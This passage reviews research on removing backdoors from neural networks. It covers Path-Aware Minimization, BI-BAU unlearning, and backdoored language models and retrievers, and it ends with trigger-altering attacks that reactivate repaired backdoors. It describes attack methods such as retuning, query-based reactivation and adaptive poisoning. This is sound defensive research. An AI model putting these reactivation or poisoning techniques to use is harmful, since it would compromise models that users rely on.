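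The networks that lie between two models also depend on the path between them, which can be curved. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a small amount of clean data to find a curved path between two backdoored networks. Networks between 10% and 90% of the way along this path resisted the backdoor, although both end networks had it.

These experiments mostly cover much longer training runs than RA, which lasts five epochs. A straight line may approximate the training path better over a short distance, but that would have to be measured separately.

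### Correlation and evidence from other settings

Min and colleagues compare five ordinary repairs with EP. Models given the ordinary repairs generally regain ASR early on the line and after RA, while the EP model does neither. This is close to a comparison between two groups, one of which contains only EP. EP is also the only repair that used the real trigger, which could explain both results.

The exceptions among the ordinary repairs would make a better test. After I-BAU on ResNet-50, for example, RA restored Blended almost fully but BadNets only slightly. If proximity is the cause, the trigger should return much later on the BadNets line than on the Blended one. Min and colleagues plot the lines for individual attacks but don't calculate how well the lines predict the individual RA results.

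Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, offers independent support. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made CIFAR-10 classifiers forget a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, then returned to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on other pictures alone. A network trained from scratch without the aeroplanes stayed at 50%. Both distance from the original weights and linear connectivity to them predicted how well a network resisted relearning. The researchers then designed methods that push the weights further away, and the resulting networks resisted relearning better. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it concerns memories of particular pictures rather than a trigger.

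*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker relationship in language models. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and relearning was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models further from the original always relearned less. Without the models made by the paper's own method, it was −0.10. A score based on which weights had moved had stronger correlations of −0.78 and −0.74, respectively. On a model with about three billion weights, a pruning method moved the weights 127 times as far as a training method called NPO, but the pruned model regained about twice as much of the forgotten material. However, the new score separates pruning from ordinary training much better than it ranks the training methods.

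Direction also mattered in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which tested whether removing one backdoor from a language model disables another. Even large changes in the model's internal activity left ASR for the second backdoor high unless they were close to the changes that directly removing that backdoor would cause.

These results count against the simple rule that more distance means more safety. They are weaker evidence against Min and colleagues' narrower claim, which concerns movement along a line defined by the backdoor itself. Testing that claim requires moving a network along the line and checking whether its resistance changes, which they attempted with Path-Aware Minimization (PAM).

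## Repairing against the nearby backdoored weights

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) fine-tunes a backdoored network but computes each update from the errors of a network slightly closer to the backdoored weights. Min and colleagues designed it to move the weights as far along the line as Exact Purification (EP) seems to, without using the real trigger.

The defender needs the backdoored weights $W_0$ and two sets of correctly labelled pictures. One set is clean. The other carries an imitation of the trigger, which BTI-DBF reconstructs. The current weights $W$ start out equal to $W_0$, and for each small batch of pictures PAM does the following:

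1. It subtracts the current weights from the backdoored ones, $W_d = W_0 - W$, to get the direction back.
2. It moves a fixed distance $\rho$ in that direction, to a probe point $\tilde W = W + \rho\,W_d/\lVert W_d\rVert$.
3. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss at the probe point.
4. It applies that gradient to the current weights, $W \leftarrow W - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

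Suppose a network has two weights, with $W_0 = (0,0)$, $W = (3,4)$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Then $W_d = (-3,-4)$. Scaling this to length $\rho$ gives a step of $(-0.3,-0.4)$, so the probe point is $(2.7, 3.6)$. If the gradient there is $(-1,-2)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, PAM adds $(0.1, 0.2)$ to $W$ rather than to the probe point. The new weights are $(3.1, 4.2)$, and their distance from $W_0$ has grown from 5 to about 5.22.

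At the first update, $W$ equals the backdoored weights $W_0$, so there is no direction from $W$ back to $W_0$, and an implementation has to take an ordinary step. While $W$ is still closer to $W_0$ than $\rho$, the probe point overshoots $W_0$. After that, it lies between the two networks.

Min and colleagues state the goal as minimising the loss at the probe point. Moving $W$ also moves the probe, so the exact gradient of that loss would keep the part of $g$ along the line and shrink the part at right angles to it by a fraction $\rho/\lVert W_d\rVert$, which is 10% in the example. The algorithm leaves out this correction, which matters less the further $W$ gets from $W_0$.

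### Why the gradient comes from further back

Training on triggered pictures can slow down soon after the trigger stops working, because the loss levels off. In the toy network of the last section, the trigger works whenever the checkerboard's weight $w$ is above 2. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, a checkerboard picture with its correct label has a loss of $\log(1+e^{w-2})$, whose slope is $1/(1+e^{2-w})$. At $w=-1$ the slope is only 0.047, so ordinary training lowers $w$ very slowly from there.

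The backdoored network had $w=5$. Three units back toward it from $w=-1$, at $w=2$, the slope is 0.5, more than ten times the slope of 0.047 at $w=-1$. PAM with $\rho=3$ would use this larger slope to update the network at $w=-1$. The slope it uses would fall to 0.047 only when the probe point reached $w=-1$, with the network itself at $w=-4$. With a single weight, PAM therefore ends up exactly $\rho$ further from the backdoor than ordinary training that stops at the same slope.

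Min and colleagues make the same argument for real networks. The attack success rate (ASR) is higher between $W$ and $W_0$ than at $W$, so gradients computed there keep correcting the backdoor after $W$ appears clean. But in 11 million dimensions the gradient needn't point along the line between $W$ and $W_0$, and the loss at the probe point could fall because the weights move perpendicular to it. The toy calculation shows why the method might work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

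The same picture suggests why PAM should reduce accuracy somewhat. Training optimizes the network at the probe point, but the user gets the network at $W$, a distance $\rho$ away.

### The difference from sharpness-aware training

FT-SAM, the repair in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also updates the weights with a gradient computed at a displaced point, and people often asked Min and colleagues whether PAM was much the same. The two methods choose the displaced point differently. Sharpness-aware training computes the gradient at $W$, moves in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and computes a second gradient there. If the loss at $(3,4)$ rose fastest as the second weight increased, a step of 0.5 would lead to $(3, 4.5)$, wherever $W_0$ was. FT-SAM uses only clean images, so its step changes the weights in a way that harms ordinary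 accuracy, and that change may have little to do with the backdoor.

PAM gets its direction by subtraction, which saves one of the two gradient computations but requires the defender to keep a copy of $W_0$ in memory.

To test whether the direction matters, Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF's imitation triggers with sharpness-aware training steps. On ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the Retuning Attack (RA) brought this combination's ASR back to 100% for BadNets and Blended, 94.12% for SSBA and 92.01% for the label-consistent attack. PAM's ASR after RA was at most 8.31% on the same four attacks. Average clean accuracy before RA was nearly equal, at 92.57% for the combination and 92.68% for PAM, so PAM's resistance didn't come from damaging the network more. But the combination may have been badly tuned, since it left Blended's ASR at 42.49% even before RA.

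Wei (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, gives a similar diagnosis, that plain fine-tuning often gets stuck in regions where loss is low on both clean and poisoned samples. Wei uses constrained optimisation to drive the weights away from their starting values. PAM moves the weights away from $W_0$ only as far as the gradients at the probe point take them, without rewarding distance itself.

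### How PAM networks respond to retraining

The table gives averages over the attacks, in per cent. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks are ResNet-18s at 5% poisoning.

| Network | ASR after RA, BTI-DBF | ASR after RA, PAM | ASR after RA, EP | Clean accuracy, backdoored → PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% | 92.09 | 4.55 | 2.22 | 94.57 → 92.68 |
| ResNet-18, 10% | 92.30 | 3.73 | 3.02 | 92.03 → 92.25 |
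| ResNet-50, 5% | 89.57 | 4.97 | 3.25 | 94.14 → 92.38 |
| DenseNet-161, 5% | 68.10 | 4.52 | 2.18 | 89.60 → 87.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.61 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 78.83 → 75.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.22 | 7.48 | 0.88 | 73.10 → 68.23 |

PAM's results are much closer to EP's than to BTI-DBF's, although PAM uses only BTI-DBF's imitations of the trigger. This makes it less likely that EP resists RA only because it trains on the exact trigger, since PAM never trains on the real one. Training on imitations probably doesn't explain PAM's resistance either, because models repaired with BTI-DBF train on similar imitations and still relearn the backdoor quickly.

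Min and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that PAM's average ASR after RA is below 4.5% "across all three datasets". The mean over all 22 combinations in the table is about 4.4%, but Tiny ImageNet alone is at 7.48%, and three of the four CIFAR-10 settings are just above 4.5%.

PAM's weakest results are against SSBA, whose success rate RA raised from 1.62% to 14.23% on ResNet-50 and from 4.47% to 14.26% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean reference models reached only 3.03% and 2.72% in the same tests. So PAM seems to have left part of the SSBA backdoor in place, though far less than FST did on ResNet-50, where the success rate after RA was 81.04%.

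The best evidence for the explanation behind PAM comes from varying $\rho$. Min and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 for all four attacks, and they give these figures for Blended:

| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR before RA | ASR after RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
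| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A longer step back gives a network that relearns the trigger less. It also keeps backdoor error high over more of the line to $W_0$, as the explanation predicts. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished repairs, because Min and colleagues changed one setting and the resistance changed with it. But a longer step also produces larger gradients, so the resistance may come from training harder on the imitation triggers.

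A run with $\rho=0$ would help to separate the two, but the smallest value reported for Blended is 0.1. BTI-DBF's own result can't be used in its place. On the same Blended network, BTI-DBF had a clean accuracy of 92.48% and an ASR of 99.80% after RA, compared with 94.03% and 33.29% for PAM at $\rho=0.1$. Either a very short step makes a large difference, or the two methods also train differently.

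### The cost in clean accuracy

Min and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by around 2%. That fits three of the four CIFAR-10 settings, where the average fell by 1.76 to 1.89 points. In the fourth, ResNet-18 at 10% poisoning, the average rose only because the label-consistent attack had cut clean accuracy to 85.80% and PAM restored it to 91.06%. For the other three attacks in that setting, accuracy fell by 1.30 to 1.65 points.

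PAM reduces clean accuracy more on the harder datasets, by 3.27 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.87 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 2.05 and 2.35 for EP. Switching from BTI-DBF to PAM sacrifices little accuracy, however, since the two methods' averages are within about 0.6 points of each other in all six settings.

### Choosing the step length without knowing the attack

For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 against Blended and SSBA, and to 0.9 against BadNets and the label-consistent attack. A real defender couldn't choose $\rho$ this way, because they wouldn't know which attack was used. But PAM can work without a separate setting for each attack. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues used 0.4 for every attack, to protect clean accuracy.

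They answer that the defender should watch clean accuracy, which anyone can measure, and choose $\rho$ to keep it above a chosen floor, such as 92%. This works well in the Blended sweep, where a defender who took the longest step that kept accuracy above the floor would choose $\rho = 0.7$ and end up with an ASR of 2.62% after RA.

The rule is reasonable, but harder to apply than it looks from the sweep. The accuracy floor has to suit the network, since the backdoored DenseNet-161 models average only 89.60% and would fail a 92% floor before any repair. Accuracy also has to be measured precisely, because it changes by only 2.04 points between the shortest and longest steps in the sweep. With 500 spare clean pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 92% is about 1.2 points, so sampling error could easily change which $\rho$ passes.

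The floor limits how much the repair may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how large a step the backdoor requires. If an attack needed a larger step than the floor allows, the defender would see acceptable accuracy and have no warning.

A value of $\rho$ that works well on one network may also be wrong for another, because $\rho$ is an absolute length. In a ResNet, a normalisation step follows each convolution, so doubling a convolution's weights doesn't change the network's predictions, but it makes the same $\rho$ a smaller step relative to those weights.

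### Dependence on the reconstructed trigger

PAM can find the direction back to $W_0$ without a trigger, but it needs triggered pictures to compute a useful gradient there. If the imitation is poor, the pictures may fail to activate the backdoor even though the probe network carries it, and the gradient will then do little to remove it.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't recover every feature of a backdoor, but argue that the imitations are good enough to train on. Their results support this for the four attacks they tried. Reconstruction also takes time. Zhu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF were the slowest of the repairs they timed, because both train extra models to find the trigger, while one pruning method took about two seconds. PAM has to run BTI-DBF's reconstruction before it can start fine-tuning. The repair in *Circumventing Backdoor Space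 via Weight Symmetry* doesn't need reconstruction, since it uses only a small fraction of clean samples.

Zhu and colleagues also ran PAM, at 10% poisoning and with 5% of the clean training data, and got much worse results. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ASR after RA was 58.10% for BadNets and 20.00% for Blended, while Min and colleagues had measured 1.47% and 7.44% at the same poisoning rate. ASR averaged 45.18% over ten attacks, which was still lower than for BTI-DBF, ANP, RNP or SAU in the same test, but average clean accuracy fell from 90.32% to 83.14%.

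They blame PAM's reliance on BTI-DBF, which they say struggles when the trigger's features overlap with those of ordinary pictures. This explanation fits PAM's failures on Refool, SIG and Narcissus, but the average without those three is still 32.44%. It also doesn't explain the result on BadNets, whose small patch is about the easiest trigger to tell apart from a picture's content.

Unreliable reconstruction may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues report two different ASRs for Blended on CIFAR-10 after BTI-DBF's repair, 5.60% in one table and 82.60% in another, apparently for the same backdoored network. Yet PAM cut Blended's ASR to 0.40% before RA, so PAM can succeed where BTI-DBF's own repair does badly.

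The step length $\rho$ is another possible cause, because Zhu and colleagues don't state which value they used. They also trained their backdoored networks for 200 epochs, twice as long as Min and colleagues did, which could change the scale of the weights and therefore the effect of a given $\rho$.

PAM's results also varied widely between datasets. After RA, the ASR for BadNets was 58.10% on CIFAR-10, 1.34% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.01% on the German traffic signs. For WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, it was 19.40%, 97.80% and zero, in the same order. PAM reduced clean accuracy most for Blended on Tiny ImageNet, from 50.08% to 25.05%. The ASR there was still 34.20% after the repair, and RA raised it to 76.00%.

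## What an unlearning task must share with the backdoor

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is limited by how well the defender can imitate the trigger. To work out which pictures a network has to train on to lose a backdoor, Zhu and colleagues drew on research into how networks forget. They based a repair, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), on the answer.

### Forgetting as overlap between tasks

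A network that learns one task and then another often gets worse at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it, but Zhu and colleagues want to use it to make a network forget only the backdoor.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, measure forgetting by how far later training shifts the network's outputs on the old task's inputs:

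$$\Delta = \sum_x \big(f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x)\big)^2.$$

To predict this quantity they use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation, in which outputs change in proportion to the weights:

$$f_{\text{after}}(x) = f_{\text{before}}(x) + g(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output for input $x$, which lists how much the output would change for a small increase in each weight. In this approximation, $g(x)$ stays fixed throughout training.

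Suppose a network has two weights, and a clean picture has gradient $(1,0)$ while a triggered picture has gradient $(0,1)$. Backdoor training adds 5 to the second weight. This raises the triggered picture's score for the attacker's class by 5 and doesn't change the clean picture's score, so the backdoored network passes ordinary tests. Fine-tuning on clean pictures doesn't remove the backdoor because it changes only the first weight.

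Suppose the defender trains on a picture with gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its overlap with each task is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 0.8 for the backdoor and 0.6 for the clean task. Lowering the triggered score by 5 takes a step of length 6.25, because $6.25 \times 0.8 = 5$. That step also lowers the clean score by $6.25 \times 0.6 = 3.75$. A picture with gradient $(0,1)$ would remove the backdoor with a step of length 5 and leave the clean score unchanged.

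Real tasks have thousands of inputs, whose gradients span many directions. Doan and colleagues compare two tasks using the overlap matrix $V_1^\top V_2$, where the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each task's gradients. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. They range from 1 for a shared direction to 0 for perpendicular ones, and larger cosines raise the upper limit on forgetting.

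An unlearning image needs a gradient like the backdoor's and a label that contradicts the backdoor. Overlap alone isn't enough, because a network that already gives the outputs the new task requires has nothing to learn and forgets nothing.

### Complete unlearning and the alignment condition

Zhu and colleagues treat a repaired network as the product of three successive tasks: the clean task, the backdoor task and the unlearning task. With $f_c$ for the network after the first task and $f_u$ for the network after the third, unlearning is complete if

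$$f_u(x) = f_c(x) \quad \text{for every clean and every triggered picture } x.$$

This is stricter than a low attack success rate (ASR), which ignores triggered pictures that the network puts in some other wrong class.

The definition covers outputs, but the Retuning Attack (RA) tests what happens after the weights change. The two are equivalent under the NTK approximation, which treats gradients as fixed. Two networks that agree on all the relevant pictures will then respond to the same retraining in the same way, so a completely unlearned network would relearn the backdoor no faster than a clean one. In a real network, the gradients change during training, so two networks with identical outputs can relearn at different speeds.

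Zhu and colleagues use the definition to derive a condition on the unlearning pictures. The gradients of these pictures should be parallel to $\theta_b - \theta_c$, the change in weights that the backdoor task caused, and perpendicular to $\theta_c - \theta_0$, the change that the clean task caused. In the example with two weights, the gradient should be $(0,1)$. Exact Purification (EP) nearly meets the first half of the condition because it trains on the triggered pictures themselves, with correct labels.

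The condition is a sensible recipe, but Zhu and colleagues' proof doesn't show that it is necessary, as they claim. They show that the total change in weights since the clean stage must leave the outputs on clean and triggered pictures unchanged, and conclude that this total must be zero. But a change perpendicular to the gradients for all those pictures would also leave the outputs unchanged, and a network with 11 million weights has many such directions.

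### How BI-BAU works

The defender has no clean network, so $\theta_b - \theta_c$ is unknown. Zhu and colleagues restate the condition in terms of pictures, requiring that a clean network give a picture its true label and that the backdoored network assign it to the attacker's class. A picture with the real trigger meets both requirements. BI-BAU searches for slightly altered pictures that also meet them, using the network under repair in place of the missing clean one.

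BI-BAU alternates between finding pictures for the current network and training the network on them. This follows expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate two unknowns by improving each in turn.

In the search, BI-BAU starts from a clean picture and adjusts it in 20 steps, changing no pixel by more than 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search has three aims:

1. The backdoored network, which stays frozen, should assign the altered picture to the attacker's class.
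2. The current network should still give it the true label, with outputs close to those of the backdoored network on the unaltered picture.
3. The alteration should shift the picture's internal features in the direction in which the last layers of the backdoored and current networks differ, at a chosen angle to the original features.

BI-BAU applies the alignment condition through its third aim. In a linear last layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is the features that enter it, so the features can substitute for the full gradient, which takes less computation but leaves out every earlier layer. A setting $k$ fixes the preferred angle between the shift and the clean features at $180 - 90k$ degrees. At $k=1$ the shift is at right angles to the clean features and interferes with them least, while at $k=0$ it points directly against them.

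At the start of the repair, the current and backdoored networks are identical, so the first two aims conflict, and the third relies on a difference between the networks' last layers that does not exist yet. The aims become compatible only as training separates the two networks.

In the training step, BI-BAU trains the current network to give the correct labels for both altered and clean pictures. It adds two terms based on how far each weight has moved from its backdoored value, with more importance given to weights that affect the outputs more. The first term penalises movement in weights that matter for clean pictures. The second is $1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the squared distance moved in weights that matter for altered pictures. It falls from 1 at $D=0$ to 0.5 at $D=1$ and 0.1 at $D=9$, so it rewards early movement most. PAM has no term that rewards distance directly.

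This targeted version assumes that the defender knows the attacker's target class. An untargeted version does not, and searches for alterations that cause any kind of error in the backdoored network.

Because of the pixel limit, the search usually can't reproduce a visible patch, which changes its pixels by much more than 25. But the altered picture only has to affect the network the way the trigger does. BI-BAU therefore avoids the separate trigger-reconstruction models that make BTI-DBF slow. On a ResNet-18, BI-BAU took 418 seconds, compared with 308 for standard training.

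### Results after retraining

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, with 5% of the clean training data available for repair. The table gives ASR after RA, in per cent. Idealised backdoor unlearning (IBU) is Zhu and colleagues' version of EP.

| Attack | PAM | BI-BAU, untargeted | IBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.10 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 20.00 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 19.40 | 12.80 | 0.10 |
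| Refool | 82.50 | 11.60 | 70.80 |
| IAD | 9.60 | 7.00 | 0.80 |
| ISSBA | 1.90 | 7.00 | 26.10 |
| SIG | 69.62 | 33.77 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus | 72.66 | 20.92 | 2.60 |
| Adap-Blend | 72.50 | 4.90 | 0.00 |
| Adap-Patch | 45.60 | 19.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 45.18 | 12.48 | 10.04 |

IAD generates a different trigger for each picture. SIG overlays a faint wave pattern on pictures of the target class and keeps their correct labels. The two Adap attacks try to make the backdoor harder to separate from normal behaviour by labelling some triggered training pictures correctly and using a weaker trigger in training than at test time.

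BI-BAU's average ASR was 12.48%, much lower than the averages of the ordinary repairs in the same test, which ranged from 51.35% for ANP to 77.73% for SAU. But BI-BAU left noticeably more of most backdoors than IBU, which trains on the real trigger. IBU's average was 10.04%, nearly all of it from two attacks, Refool and ISSBA. On the other eight attacks, IBU averaged 0.44% and BI-BAU 13.29%, and BI-BAU had the higher ASR on every one.

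PAM's failures on Refool, SIG and Narcissus are clearly reactivation. Before RA, the attacks' success rates were 6.70%, 4.04% and 0.00%, so all three networks would have passed the standard test. On Tiny ImageNet, RA raised the success rate of SIG from 1.16% to 97.44% and that of Narcissus from zero to 100%, while Refool had survived the repair with a success rate of 89.90%. On the German traffic signs, Refool rose from 0.01% to 91.29% and SIG from zero to 51.60%.

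Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to low orthogonality, meaning that the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks overlap. This is plausible for SIG and Narcissus, because every poisoned picture belongs to the target class, so the network can learn the trigger along with the class's ordinary features. BTI-DBF's imitation, which PAM trains on, may then lack part of the trigger.

BI-BAU also struggled with these attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset, where the untargeted version's ASR after RA was 96.72% for SIG and 66.68% for Narcissus. Its average over the ten attacks was 31.91%, compared with 4.24% for IBU. The targeted version averaged 13.53% on Tiny ImageNet, 16.74% on CIFAR-10 and 11.26% on the traffic signs, which was better than the untargeted version on Tiny ImageNet but worse on the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target class has to use the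 untargeted version.

The method did best on the traffic signs with a VGG19 network, where the untargeted version averaged 4.66%. On a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the untargeted version averaged 19.30%, and the figure for BadNets rose from 3.30% to 54.98%. Zhu and colleagues give no results for other repairs on the transformer, so it is hard to judge how difficult the transformer is to repair.

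BI-BAU also reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average from 90.32% to 84.18%, compared with 87.35% for IBU. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the average from 47.82% to 36.29%, though IBU, which uses the real trigger, also lowered it to 38.67%. General damage to the network probably doesn't explain the resistance to RA, because networks treated with PAM lost slightly more accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still relearned most of the backdoors.

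### Testing the alignment terms

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of BI-BAU to see which ones mattered, using BadNets, Refool, IAD and ISSBA on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training, without the added terms, left an average ASR of 5.32%, which RA raised to 65.67%. Adding only the terms meant to align unlearning with the backdoor lowered ASR after RA to 6.82% but reduced clean accuracy from 85.12% to 80.82%. Adding only the terms that protect clean accuracy raised ASR after RA to 74.62%. With both groups, ASR after RA was 5.50% and clean accuracy was 84.16%.

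This is the best evidence for the alignment condition, since the alignment terms made a difference of nearly 60 points. The standard test would not have shown this difference, because ASR before RA differed by only 2.32 points. However, only one of the two terms aligns features during the search, while the other rewards moving away from the backdoored weights. Zhu and colleagues don't test them separately, so the improvement may come partly or mainly from the second term. The experiment also leaves out SIG and Narcissus, for which alignment should be hardest.

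### How far the theory fits these networks

The NTK approximation works best for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Zhu and colleagues trained their ResNet-18s for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and didn't check whether the gradients stayed fixed. The gradients probably changed, since networks like these normally learn new internal features as they train.

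The proof also assumes that the clean and backdoor tasks are exactly perpendicular. This has some basis, since *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that earlier work identified perpendicular gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. But Zhu and colleagues say that Refool, SIG and Narcissus depart from this pattern, so the proof doesn't cover the attacks where they most want to improve.

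A further assumption is that the order of the first two tasks doesn't matter. In ordinary poisoning, the network learns both together, and usually learns the backdoor within a few epochs. Zhu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the backdoor first and another on the clean task first, and both ended with accuracy and ASR similar to those from ordinary poisoning. They tried only BadNets, whose small patch has little in common with a picture's content. They also mixed some data from each task into the other's training, so the backdoor-first network was still trained on 1% of the poisoned pictures, about 50, during its clean stage. Five poisoned pictures are enough to revive BadNets in many repaired networks, so the steady ASR doesn't show that the backdoor would have survived clean training alone.

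The theory doesn't determine how to set BI-BAU either. Zhu and colleagues used $k=0.8$ for ordinary attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the Adap attacks, which correspond to preferred angles of 108, 144 and 162 degrees. For the last five attacks, they also multiplied the learning rate by five and divided the weight of the penalty protecting clean accuracy by 100. A real defender wouldn't know which group the attack belonged to. Using the stronger settings every time would be safer, but lowering $k$ also reduces clean accuracy.

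### Attackers who know the method

Zhu and colleagues tested backdoors designed to resist BI-BAU. If the repair relies on separating the backdoor task from the clean one, the attacker's best response is to make them overlap. The researchers modified the two Adap attacks so that, during poisoning, training also pulled the features of triggered pictures towards those of ordinary pictures in the target class. This attacker has to control the training, since poisoning the data isn't enough.

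The backdoors still failed after RA, with an ASR of 6.60% for the modified Adap-Blend and 8.80% for the modified Adap-Patch. But clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%, as the example with two weights would predict, because undoing the backdoor also changes outputs on clean pictures. A defender might reject that loss and choose a weaker repair, which would help the attacker. Zhu and colleagues concede that even stronger overlap might defeat the method. They don't report attacks built to exploit their other design choices, such as the limit on pixel changes.

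### Planting and unlearning a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. According to Zhu and colleagues, this should work only if unlearning the planted backdoor changes the network in much the same way as unlearning the original would.

Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tried this on a search retriever, a network that ranks documents by relevance to a question. The attacker had trained the retriever to return unhelpful documents when the question contained the word "author". A language model then used the returned documents to answer the question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, the trigger lowered the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 57.04 to 28.07.

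Xu and colleagues planted a second backdoor that led every question with the defender's trigger to one chosen document. On 512 training examples, that document's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor remained. At the best point in the unlearning, the F1 score on questions with the attacker's trigger was 25.99, slightly worse than before the repair. A version that spread the planted backdoor over many documents reached 27.54, and longer unlearning brought no consistent improvement.

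The result fits the alignment condition, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much the two backdoors' gradients overlapped. They adapted the repair from a method for image classifiers, using their own training settings, and say that an effective version for retrievers hasn't been found yet. The original backdoor persisted throughout, so this isn't a case of reactivation.

The same strategy has worked in some language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* describes models with several backdoors, each triggered by its own three-word phrase. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Unlearning the backdoors that forced text into capitals or lower case also suppressed the French one. Unlearning a backdoor that produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost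 intact, as did further training on clean text alone.

A defender can't tell in advance whether removal will carry over to an unknown backdoor, because comparing how the two removals change the model's internal activity requires running the model on the unknown trigger.

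## Altering the trigger while the model stays fixed

Two papers from 2024 test whether an attacker who can't change a repaired network can still revive its backdoor by slightly altering the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu search for a single faint pattern to add to every triggered picture. Min and colleagues train a small network to compute a different pattern for each picture, a method they call the Query-based Reactivation Attack (QRA).

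Both methods greatly raise the attack success rate (ASR). It is harder to show that the old backdoor causes the increase, because adversarial examples fool clean networks too.

### One pattern for every triggered picture

Let $T(x)$ be a picture with the original trigger, $c$ the attacker's class, and $p_k$ the probability that the repaired network gives to class $k$. Zhu, Liang and Wu look for the pattern $\Delta$ that solves

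$$\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_x\Big[-\log p_c\big(T(x)+\Delta\big)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne c}p_k\big(T(x)+\Delta\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The first term falls as the probability of the attacker's class rises, and the second falls as the probability of the strongest rival class drops. Suppose the attacker's class has a probability of 0.3. If the strongest rival has 0.6, the loss is 2.12 and the attack fails. If the strongest rival has 0.2, the loss is 1.43 and the attack succeeds.

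The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the pattern faint. In the main experiments, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Although the paper calls this altering the trigger, the pattern can cover the whole picture, even when the original trigger is a small patch in the corner.

An attacker who has the weights can find $\Delta$ by gradient descent, using 1,000 triggered pictures. One who sees only the output scores has to search by trial and error, so Zhu, Liang and Wu adapted the Square Attack, an existing method for fooling a classifier on one picture at a time. Each step changes the pattern inside a square, tests the result on all the pictures, and keeps the change if the total loss falls.

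The limit of 10,000 queries per picture is generous, since a full search over 1,000 pictures would take ten million queries. But in a test on Blended, the number of pictures had little effect on the query attack, so an attacker might need far fewer pictures.

### Results on repaired CIFAR-10 networks

The main experiment combines seven backdoor attacks with six repairs (Neural Cleanse, NAD, I-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST) on a variant of ResNet-18. Five have appeared already: BadNets, Blended, SSBA, WaNet and Input-Aware (IAD). The other two attacks are LF, which uses a smooth trigger without fine detail, and Trojan, whose trigger is computed to activate chosen neurons.

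Across the 42 repaired networks, the attack success rate averages 16.98% with the original trigger. Altering the trigger raises the average to 93.92% for an attacker with access to the weights and 59.93% for one with query access.

The starting figure is high mainly because it includes the four of seven backdoors that Neural Cleanse failed to remove. Excluding Neural Cleanse, the average is 8.94% before altering the trigger, 93.17% after altering it using the model's weights, and 57.59% after altering it using queries.

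In only the 32 networks where the repair had brought ASR below 10%, ASR averaged 2.29% with the original trigger, 92.13% when the attacker altered the trigger using the weights, and 55.47% when the attacker used queries. The high ASR for an attacker with the weights therefore hardly depends on the failed repairs. The one clear exception to it is I-BAU against Input-Aware, where ASR rose only from 0.02% to 21.78%.

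The query search sometimes produced a trigger that worked less well than the original. After repair with Neural Cleanse, LF had an ASR of 99.06% with the original trigger and 80.51% with the altered one. On the FST network, the altered trigger lowered LF's ASR from 5.43% to 1.16%. The search starts from a pattern that may interfere with the trigger, and it keeps changes that lower the loss even if they don't raise ASR. A sensible attacker would go back to the original trigger in these cases, which would raise the query search's average ASR over all 42 networks to 62.74%.

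### The same search on clean networks

Zhu, Liang and Wu ran both searches on clean reference models as well. These are the average ASRs in per cent.

| Network and data | Clean, with weights | Repaired, with weights | Clean, with queries | Repaired, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
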